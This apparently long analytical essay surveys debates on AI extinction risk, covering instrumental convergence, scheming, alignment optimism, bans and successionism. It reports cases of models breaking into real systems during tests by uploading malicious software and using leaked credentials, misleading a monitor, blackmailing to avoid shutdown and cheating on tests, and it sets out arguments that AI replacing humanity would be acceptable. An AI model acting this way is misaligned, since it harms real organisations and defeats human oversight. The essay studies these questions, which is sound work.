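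Another version of the objection concerns how consistently a system pursues a goal. Grace argues that goal-directedness comes in degrees. A thermostat has very little of it, and at the other extreme is a system that would upgrade your house, influence your culture and build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Humans are somewhere in between. Grace calls systems that push towards a goal without consistently maximising anything *pseudo-agents*, and she thinks weak ones could be very useful. For example, a robot could tidy your house by following a huge number of simple rules about where to move its body, with no tendency to look for strange new ways of tidying or to make itself better at it.

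Proponents of the risk argument often reply that inconsistent systems will be under pressure to become more consistent, because inconsistency puts them at a disadvantage. Grace accepts that there is some pressure but doubts that it must make them more consistent. She imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges and pears inconsistently, so it decides to value them equally. It is no more consistent than before, because it still ranks apples above pears through bananas and oranges, and pears above apples directly.

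Companies that want goal-directed AI also have a commercial reason to limit how goal-directed it is, because they don't want it to cause expensive disasters while pursuing its goals. Similarly, employers often prefer a person who predictably follows the rules to one who will do anything for the company. Grace expects buyers to settle for moderately goal-directed AI, though probably more goal-directed than is good for society, because other people will bear some of the harm.

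An AI's goals may also be too short-term to be dangerous. An AI whose only goal is to win its current timed chess game has no reason to spend that time gathering money to invest in playing better.

Grace wrote this in 2022, when the best-known AI systems answered one request at a time. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so AI no longer only responds to questions. Her point about degrees still holds, but it does not settle how far these agents will go when the ordinary way of doing a task fails.

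### Whether most goals lead to a search for power

Instrumental convergence is the usual answer to people who say that most goals are harmless. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that often go under this name:

- *Goal realisation*: some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
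- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The argument for extinction risk depends on catastrophic goal pursuit, the claim that AI systems would seek power or resources to a catastrophic degree. Many writers defend only goal realisation, the claim that power or resources would help AI systems achieve their goals. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Gallow makes a similar point about trade-offs. A billion dollars would be useful to him, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because he would rather spend the time on other things.

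Several researchers have tried to support instrumental convergence with mathematics. In the best-known *power-seeking theorems*, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved, roughly, that under certain conditions the best strategy for most possible goals keeps more options open.

Suppose, for example, that an AI can let people switch it off, which leads to outcome A, or it can stay on and then choose between outcomes B, C and D. We know nothing about its goal except that it ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, without ties. A comes first in six of the 24 possible rankings. In the other 18, or three-quarters of them, the AI does better by staying on. If staying on gave it a choice of 99 outcomes instead of three, it would do better by avoiding shutdown under 99% of the possible goals.

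This is a real result, but it only counts possible goals. Developers don't choose an AI's goal at random, and if they successfully train it to accept being switched off, A is much more likely to come first. The example also leaves out any downside to resisting shutdown, and B, C and D need not involve harm to humans. Thorstad concludes that the theorems do not establish catastrophic goal pursuit.

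Gallow asks what we could predict about "Sia", a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. If Sia makes a single choice between two actions, each is equally likely to be the better one for her. With three actions, each has at least a 25% chance of being her choice. He finds that Sia would be somewhat biased towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

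Gallow's results are compatible with the shutdown example. If only A and B are compared, each is equally likely to be the AI's favourite. Staying on is the favourite more often because it leaves three outcomes available, which is the bias towards having more choices that Gallow describes. But in practice, staying on might also make the future harder to predict, and the bias towards certainty that he describes would then favour shutdown. In an online reply to a critic, Gallow said he had "no idea" which of these biases would be stronger in a given decision.

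*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that instrumental convergence contains at least some truth but may not help us predict much, because we often can't say which of an agent's options brings more power until we know what the agent wants. The idea is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

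If this is right, the criticism of instrumental convergence applies better to today's AI than to the superintelligence that MIRI fears. Most people who might like to rule the world don't try, partly because they would almost certainly fail. A superintelligence might not have that reason to hold back. Gallow warns against assuming that it would lose little by seizing power, because what counts as a loss depends on what the agent wants. An AI that cared about us would consider our deaths an enormous loss, however easily it could cause them.

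The main question is therefore which goals training is likely to produce. Thorstad points out that an AI would be slightly misaligned if it valued people drinking green tea a little too much. A catastrophe requires a much more misaligned AI, such as one that hardly minds disempowering humanity, or one that cares so much about something else that it would accept our disempowerment to get it.

Some AI systems have learned the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, and when keys were plentiful, it ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that examples like this often involve very simple systems, and that modern language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living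 human a tumour to speed up its research. GPT-4o answered that it would not, because its goal was to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

This is good evidence against the old idea that an AI would take every instruction literally because it didn't know any better. It is weaker evidence about how an AI will behave, since a model can answer a moral question correctly and then act against that answer. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic recalls that Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices in a business test, although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical.

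### Whether a misaligned AI would spare us

An AI with the wrong goals might still let us live. Grace argues that small differences in values need not be catastrophic, because people differ too, and most of us don't think it a disaster that other people will shape the future. If an AI's values fell within the range of human disagreement, we might be no worse off than if other people were in charge. We therefore need to know how close an AI's values must be to ours, and Grace thinks nobody knows.

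Yudkowsky has argued that human value is "fragile". For example, an AI that understood everything we value except our dislike of boredom might give us the same perfect moment over and over. Grace thinks this is the kind of mistake people make when they try to list their values from memory, as a child might draw a face and forget the nose. Neural networks that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose when they generate a face. If AI can learn our values as well as it has learned faces, it may get them very nearly right.

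The comparison with faces is encouraging, but producing a typical face is easier than searching for the best possible future. A search for the best option tends to find extreme ones, where a small error in the AI's values could matter much more. Grace also mentions that an AI might understand that it is in training and pretend to have the values its developers want. Its real values could then be very far from ours, however well it behaved.

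Even an AI with alien values might care about us slightly. The Earth is a tiny part of the universe, so a superintelligence that could use the rest would give up very little by leaving the Earth to us. However, it would start on Earth, and before it could reach other planets it might badly want the materials and energy we live on. A slight interest in humans might also lead it to keep a few of us in captivity, as we do with rare animals.

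Trade is another reason a superintelligence might let us live. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, so humans might still have work to offer. But our work might not earn enough to feed us. Horses could still pull carts after engines became cheap, but people kept far fewer of them. Trade also depends on the stronger side respecting property, and a superintelligence might gain more by taking what we have than by trading for it.

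Some people suggest instead that a superintelligence would leave Earth, since space has much more energy and material. It might, but it could leave copies of itself behind. It might also worry that we would build a rival while it was away.

All of these possibilities depend on details of the AI's goals that nobody can predict now. They are good reasons to doubt that a misaligned superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but they don't make our survival likely enough to count on.

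### What AI systems did in 2026

The debate about motives has mostly concerned hypothetical systems, but there is now some evidence from real ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and its September assessment covers all four but examines the fourth in less depth.

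In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because someone had misconfigured the test. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

The behaviour of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, worried the company most. To reach its target, Mythos set out to upload malicious software to PyPI, a public site from which programmers install code. It needed an account, so it looked for an email address. When an email provider required a phone number, Mythos tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for one, and eventually it found a free email service that worked. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and one leaked login details, which Mythos used to enter a real security company's database.

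Throughout this, Mythos kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took these statements largely at face value, but later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased. When its researchers showed Mythos the same evidence one piece at a time, it judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly recognised the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

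Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model wrongly decided that it was working in a copy of the entire internet, and stopped its attack once it noticed the mistake. It may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran that part of the test.

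Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It found no attempt to conceal their actions and no sign of goals beyond those tasks. Its conclusions do not cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported while testing Mythos 5.

These incidents seriously undermine the idea that an AI must be malicious to do harm. Nobody gave Mythos a hostile goal, and it doesn't seem to have developed one. It looked for money, login details and access because they would help with an ordinary assignment. Instrumental convergence predicts the same behavior on a much larger scale. Mythos also found unusual routes to its goal when the obvious ones failed, which Grace's house-tidying robot would not do. A far more powerful AI with the same habit could cause a disaster without wishing anyone harm.

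But the incidents don't show that current models have lasting hostile goals. When Anthropic inserted a plain statement that the site was on the public internet, Mythos never uploaded the software by its original route, although in 22% of trials it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to stay within the task made it stop 90% of the time if it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. An AI that consistently put its goal above everything else would be harder to interrupt. Mythos looks more like one of Grace's pseudo-agents, whose behaviour depends heavily on what has just happened.

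The finding of no concealment also warrants some caution. Mythos gave contradictory answers when researchers questioned it, and it admitted possible harm about twice as often when they told it its answer was private. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of its actions when the monitor could see the reasoning and about half when it could not. An AI can apparently mislead the people watching it without trying to.

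Some motive doubters hope a superintelligence would behave well because it could never be sure it wasn't still in a test. Anthropic's results are evidence against this. In a simulated version of the security test that Anthropic built, Mythos did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In all of those runs it believed the situation was fake in some way, and it seems to have treated this as permission. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in about a third of runs. These figures are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because another AI was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right that the situation was fake.

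Newer models have improved somewhat. On a separate test that scores biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, Anthropic's 2025 models averaged between about 4.5 and 6, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. Anthropic also simulated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. None of the released models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat at its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. A model's willingness to do harm can therefore depend heavily on its training, even if nobody trains it to be hostile.

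## The view that people will make AI safe in time

Alignment optimists accept that people could build a dangerous AI, but expect developers to train away its faults in time, or governments to stop anyone from building it.

Optimists disagree about how much effort this will take. In their essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who run the website AI Optimists, put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks people could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, but only with the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Unlike Belrose and Pope's estimate, his figure is not a prediction of what will happen.

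### Control over training

Belrose and Pope compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents can influence a child's brain only from the outside, through examples, rewards and punishments, and most children still grow up reasonably kind. Developers have much more control over a neural network. They can read every number inside it, choose all its inputs, reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. They also train it by *gradient descent*, a procedure that calculates how to adjust each of those numbers to improve the network's output slightly. Belrose and Pope think gradient descent would probably eliminate a secret plot by turning the parts of the network that support it into something more useful.

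Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, doubts that parents deserve much of the credit for kind children. He thinks that evolution gave humans innate drives towards compassion and fitting in, and that nobody knows how to write equivalent drives for an AI. He also points out that reading a network's numbers is very different from understanding them. If a model reliably answers "apple" when we expected "banana", it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, another reply to the essay, accepts that researchers can probably work out what happens inside AI systems but raises the concern that they will do so too late.

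Another dispute is about which kind of AI the essay covers. Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to keep learning as they work, as human brains do, so the results of an experiment might no longer apply once the system has learned more. Belrose replies that developers can include this learning in their experiments. That seems right for a week of learning, but it would be hard to test years of it before releasing the system.

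Control over training also helps only if developers reward the right things. In a comment on Byrnes's post, the AI researcher Sam Marks agrees with Belrose and Pope about many of the advantages but worries that human judges may reward answers that look good to them over answers that are good. If they do, better control over training will make the AI better at giving answers that look good, whether or not they are.

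### The dispute over counting arguments

Some people expect training to produce *schemers*, AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims while planning to gain power later. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a central reason for this expectation, which they take from Carlsmith's work on scheming:

1. An AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training so that it can pursue that goal later.
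2. An AI that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals.
3. There are therefore many more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost every way of filling in the remaining answers is wrong, so by the same reasoning the network should have memorised its examples and failed on all other pairs. But networks trained this way do learn to add numbers they have not seen. Researchers have deliberately built networks that fit their examples and fail on new ones, but ordinary training rarely produces them.

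Belrose and Pope argue that it is a mistake to treat every possible outcome of training as equally likely. That assumption works for dice because people make them so that each side is equally likely to come up. Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a separate "goal" inside it that training could get wrong. In their view, describing an AI's goals is a way of summarising its behaviour, so an AI that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goals in every sense that matters. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

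Defenders of the counting argument answer that it doesn't have to treat all outcomes as equally likely. Training favours simple patterns, and a count that gives simple patterns more weight correctly predicts that networks will learn addition. The same count may still predict bad goals, since the simplest goal that fits the training might not be the one developers want.

The comparison with addition also fails because new tests might not expose a schemer. A network that had only memorised its examples would get new sums wrong, and its developers would notice, but a schemer would do well on new tests too because good behaviour would serve its plan. Developers also can't easily include in training the situation that matters most, in which the AI really could take over.

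One experiment gives both sides some support. An agent that was supposed to collect a coin learned the goal of running to the right instead, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level. Once the researchers knew to vary the coin's position, they corrected the goal by moving the coin in only a few percent of the training rounds.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) argues that counting possible AI systems provides some evidence about whether AI will be friendly, but less the further the counting gets from how developers actually train AI. It draws on a puzzle about a random line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is a third if we pick the line's two ends at random, a half if we pick its distance from the center at random, and a quarter if we pick its midpoint at random. The share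 of possible AI systems that are friendly likewise depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

It seems most reasonable to conclude that a counting argument alone can't show that AI will almost certainly scheme, but that the failure of one argument for scheming doesn't justify a 0.1% estimate of its probability either. An estimate that low needs strong evidence about what training does produce, which Belrose and Pope discuss only briefly.

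### Fixing problems as they appear

LeCun expects people to develop AI gradually and correct it as they go. *Why They Disagree* reconstructs his argument from a podcast interview, starting from the premise that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. If an AI tries to manipulate you, your own AI assistant will be at least as clever and will block it, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. New methods also spread quickly through the industry, so no single developer will keep a decisive lead.

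Recent experience gives this approach some support. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) writes that he became worried in early 2025 as an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Models that had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests and deceived people, and most would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then added fairly simple training material. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, blackmail and similar misbehaviour fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests. Scores also improved greatly within six months on Leike's broader measure, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. He calls this measure very imperfect but the best available.

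Developers are also trying to teach models the reasons behind their rules. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training explains why its Claude models should behave in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. A model that has learned the purpose of a rule may apply it sensibly in a situation nobody foresaw. But a model can also know a principle and break it, as Claude Fable 5 did when it fixed prices. Because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values, the constitution says Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight.

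Yampolskiy objects that people may not get a second try. A company can recover from a cyberattack and repair its software, but nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that kills everyone. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run without a single error for a century or more.

This standard is too strict for LeCun's approach, which can tolerate many errors as long as the survivable ones come first. The incidents of 2026 suggest that developers do get warnings. It is still unclear whether they will understand the warnings, and whether repairs made on weaker systems will work on stronger ones. Leike says that researchers have so far been doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can still read and understand what their models produce. He considers aligning systems that people can't understand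 an unsolved problem.

### Whether good behaviour in tests carries over

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, says that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but that the difficulty is knowing whether they will stay that way in new situations.

A few months after Leike described his progress, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or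 because the models recognised that they were in a test. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from better training, but it may not if the models only recognised the test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also lists several limits to this conclusion, including that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

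In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They based their fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it gives alignment optimists little support. If a model is safe because it can't do enough damage, it will become less safe as it becomes more capable, unless alignment or oversight also improves.

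AI capabilities may already be close to a level that calls for more caution. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July, but again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models are becoming harder to oversee.

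*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) points out that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. This is a problem for optimists, since an error rate that is acceptable in an assistant that drafts emails may be far too high in one that runs a power grid.

### Using AI for alignment research

Leike thinks people can leave the job of aligning a superintelligence to an AI, provided they build one that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Researchers could check this AI's work because it would be at about their own level and in their own field. If humans could in principle align a superintelligence, the AI could too, and much faster.

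AI already does some of the work of alignment research. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers wrote most of their code by hand, and a year later Claude wrote almost all of it. Claude also read most of the records of model behaviour to look for signs of misalignment.

The weakest part of the plan is work that is hard to grade, such as deciding which experiments are worth doing. Anthropic spent much of 2025 on this kind of task and made little progress, and in November 2026 Epoch AI found a similar weakness in models' research. Leike suggests letting models try a great many ideas and then repeating the most interesting results to check them.

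A reader of Leike's essay replied that repeating research may not reveal the most important mistakes. Human scientists correct mistakes because different groups make different errors and criticise one another. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle misjudgement, so repeating the work would not reveal it.

Belrose and Pope are more confident. They argue that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, and that this can continue indefinitely. Greenblatt, commenting on Byrnes's post, accepts the argument if each generation can make the next one truly aligned, but objects that people might only manage to put enough safeguards around an AI to get useful work from it. Those safeguards could fail once the work became too hard for people to check, and the process would then stop.

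Another problem is that AI can accelerate the development of more dangerous AI as well as safety research. Greenblatt imagines that safety might require the equivalent of the 300 best researchers working for 500 years. He is somewhat optimistic that AI could do this much work in time if people can delay the next step in AI development by one to three years at a critical point. The technical plan may therefore depend on a political plan to secure that delay.

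### Competition, pauses and bans

Even an easy technical solution would help only if people used it. Byrnes expects that some people who want to win a war or make a fortune will build an AI that pursues a result single-mindedly. Others might trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or build an unrestrained AI to see what happens. He thinks these possibilities alone make a 1% estimate of the risk too low. Competition also makes caution harder, because the company that builds advanced AI first keeps most of the rewards, while everyone shares the danger.

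Companies sometimes slow down despite competition. In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and a company acting alone cannot stop its rivals.

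Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider several versions of a ban, from one on anything more powerful than existing systems to one on all machine learning. People could still disagree about where to draw the line under the milder version. Any ban would have to apply to everyone. Governments could enforce it through treaties like those on chemical weapons, and could monitor the advanced chips that large models need, which are scarce and very hard to make. A strong taboo, like the one against human cloning, might also help.

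It is harder to see what would persuade governments to agree. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that public debate might lead people to see the danger, as they came to reject slavery, or that AI systems might persuade people to accept a ban. The most straightforward route is an accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which injured nobody but made new reactors in the United States much harder to build. But deadly accidents don't always lead to bans, since cars kill more than a million people a year and no country has banned them.

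Small accidents will probably happen, but they probably won't lead to a ban. An accident big enough to guarantee one might leave few survivors. A ban would also require people to believe that AI caused the accident and that a simple repair wouldn't prevent another. No ban has followed the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, which did not meet this condition well because someone had misconfigured the tests.

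This leads Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to an objection to safety research. Suppose a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed, development continues, and a few years later a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. Without the safety system, the loss of the city might have led to a ban that saved everyone else. They therefore suggest that safety researchers should put some of their effort into "accident leveraging", making it more likely that an accident leads to a ban.

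The scenario is possible, but it is a poor reason to let an accident happen. The people in the city would certainly die, while the ban might never come or might not last. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that preventing a particular accident may still be right. They also mention that a near miss could be enough to bring a ban. If so, researchers can prevent the disaster and then publicize how close it came.

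### Small risks over long periods

Suppose alignment and oversight work well, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.1% a year. The chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Over a thousand years it falls to about 37%. The table gives the total risk for three constant annual risks, assuming each year is independent.

| Annual risk | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
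|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use similar reasoning against the hope that oversight will protect us for thousands of years. Every safeguard has a weak point, such as a person who misses a warning or a shutdown switch that fails.

The chance of a serious failure grows with heavy use, as it does with time. When Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for incidents like the break-ins, it found only the four it already knew about. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of them. Failures this serious are clearly rare, but companies run their models so often that even a rare failure will eventually happen.

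The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the annual risk stays the same. If the risk started at 1% a year and halved every ten years, the total would never exceed about 18%. Optimists can reasonably hope for a decline like this, because better AI could help make AI safer.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that the decline would be steady, because new abilities will sometimes arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe. A few such periods could be enough for a disaster. Success may also encourage people to take more risk. If today's systems are safe, developers will want to build more powerful ones, and they may accept slightly less control in return for much more power.

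A ban faces the same problem, since it would have to last through every change of government and every temptation to cheat. No technology restricted after accidents has stayed restricted for anything like a thousand years. Permanent safety requires the annual risk to keep falling, so people would have to keep improving their safeguards long after AI had started to seem safe.

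## The view that replacing humanity with AI would be acceptable

Successionists can grant that a superintelligence will arrive, take over and leave no humans alive, and still deny that this would be bad, at least if it is the right kind of AI. People who would risk extinction for cures and wealth hold a different view, because they want humans to be there to enjoy the benefits.

"Replacement" can mean several things. In the version relevant to extinction, separate AI systems take our place and no humans remain. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) points out in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many technologists reject this version but want transformed humans, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers, to replace our biological species. Others favour what Teslo (2026) calls "handover" in *Handing over humanity*, where people survive but let AI decide the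 direction of their civilisation. Handover is not a defence of extinction, although Sienicki and Sienicki would still count it as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

### AI as humanity's descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec was less alarmed than many people by the prospect of intelligent machines outliving humanity, because he considered them "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form" (quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, 2025). The economist Robin Hanson has argued that our biological descendants would also develop values we found strange, so we need a reason to mind such values more in artificial descendants.

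In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship alone is little reason to hand over power. The Nazis were human, he said, but we would not want to give power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. He compared shaping AI's values to raising children, since good parents don't plan a child's whole career but try to teach honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone can agree on. He accepted that we might teach general principles, and added that any change should be voluntary.

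The comparison with children is a good argument against trying to control the distant future in detail, but a poor one for extinction, because having a child is no reason to get rid of the rest of the family. The philosopher Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that doing so could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after our deaths. His argument doesn't give us a reason to stop having human descendants.

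AI's descent from us also guarantees very little about what it would be like. A researcher at a major AI company told a reporter for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that he could accept human extinction because AI had been trained on human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. By that standard, the human spirit would also live on in an AI that was trained on all our books but cared only about counting grains of sand.

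### Succession as progress

Sutton also thinks succession is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Grace would question the last step, since she doubts that power follows so directly from intelligence. But even if Sutton is right about all four steps, his conclusion is only a forecast. Being unavoidable wouldn't make succession good, any more than it makes death good. Sutton acknowledges that succession could turn out well or badly.

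Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming it. He considers the present state of the world "pretty bad", so he is open to change. He also sees the arrival of designed minds as one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he recommends embracing this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

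The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. He bases his idea of progress on physics. In a text that Kulveit quotes, he claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, and he wants to help this process along. Vox quotes him as saying that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

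Even if Verdon is right about the physics, his conclusion needs a further moral premise, that we should promote whatever the universe tends towards. A forest fire turns a great deal of free energy into entropy, but nobody thinks that is a reason to start one. Evolutionary success is a poor moral guide for the same reason, since a parasite that spread through the galaxy would be very successful in evolutionary terms without its spread being good.

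Patel's simpler reply to Sutton's dissatisfaction with the present was that many Russians in the early 1900s had good reason to want change, but would have been wise to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind.

### Successors worth more than us

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, does try to specify what kind of successor he wants, which he calls a "worthy successor". According to the TechTarget journalists Sutner and Ajao, he means a being more intelligent and capable than all of humanity, better at surviving, and "(subsequently)" of greater moral value. At a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, he suggested that humanity may be carrying a flame of consciousness that AI could carry much further, and that AI might experience bliss we can't imagine.

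The word "subsequently" in Faggella's definition implies that moral value follows from capability, which needs an argument. Stockfish is far more capable than any human at chess, but this gives it no moral value. We also don't usually think a clever person's life matters more than anyone else's. If moral value depends on the quality of a being's experience, we would have to examine that experience, and we might learn little from the being's intelligence.

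The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives a much more careful argument. It concludes that once we can design artificial creatures that have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should bring about our own extinction to make room for them. The argument depends on roughly the following premises.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
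|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness. | Empirical and conceptual |
| 2. People will be able to leave out most of the faults that spoil human lives, such as ageing and cruelty. | Empirical |
| 3. The resulting lives would be much better than human lives. | Moral, since it depends on what makes a life good |
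| 4. The land, energy and materials that sustain humans would do more good if they sustained these creatures. | Mostly empirical |
| 5. Humanity could come to an end at a comparatively small cost to the people alive at the time. | Empirical, and moral about what counts as a cost |
| 6. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist. | Moral |
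| 7. Humanity has no special value that would outweigh the gain. | Moral |

Shiller rejects forcing extinction on people who don't want it, and under his proposal nobody would have to die early. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He claims that stepping aside would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do, but not that refusing would be wrong.

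Shiller spends most of his effort on premise 6. He starts from the more familiar idea that we shouldn't take a small benefit if future generations will suffer greatly for it, for instance by continuing to warm the planet. Climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so different people would be born under a different policy. The people who suffer from a bad policy would therefore not have existed without it, and we can't say that it made them worse off. If the policy is still wrong, Shiller argues, it must be because we chose a future with less well-being over one with more. That seems to be an equally good reason to choose a future with much more well-being when we can.

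He adds that a rule against harming the future, with no matching reason to benefit it, would forbid almost everything, because nearly every important policy has some bad long-term effects. We need to be able to weigh the good effects against the bad ones.

This is a strong argument that we have some reason to improve the future, whoever will live in it. It is less clear that this reason is strong enough to justify ending a species. A person could also accept premise 6 for choices between groups of future humans but not for choices between humans and something else. She would then have to reject premise 7 and explain why being human matters.

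### What might be irreplaceable about humans

Shiller considers three objections to replacement. One is that our imperfections give life its depth, because an achievement means little without obstacles. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures obstacles too, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery by luck. He adds that we don't teach our children to manage money badly so that they will appreciate financial stability later.

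Another objection is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller thinks it would be easier to start from scratch than to repair human bodies, which did not evolve to be easy to repair, and that humans would still need a lot of food and space. But if the successors could go on living good lives for millions of years, delaying the replacement by a few centuries would lose comparatively little. Kulveit argues that humans could become much wiser, both individually and collectively. This is a good reason to leave the decision to people wiser than us, even for someone convinced by Shiller's argument.

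The last objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could be much more varied than we are. He also concedes that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities, in which case humanity would not be extinct.

Shiller does not claim to have proved that we should replace ourselves. He says readers can treat his argument as a *reductio*, in which an unacceptable conclusion shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false. Such readers still have to say which assumption they reject.

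### Consent and loyalty

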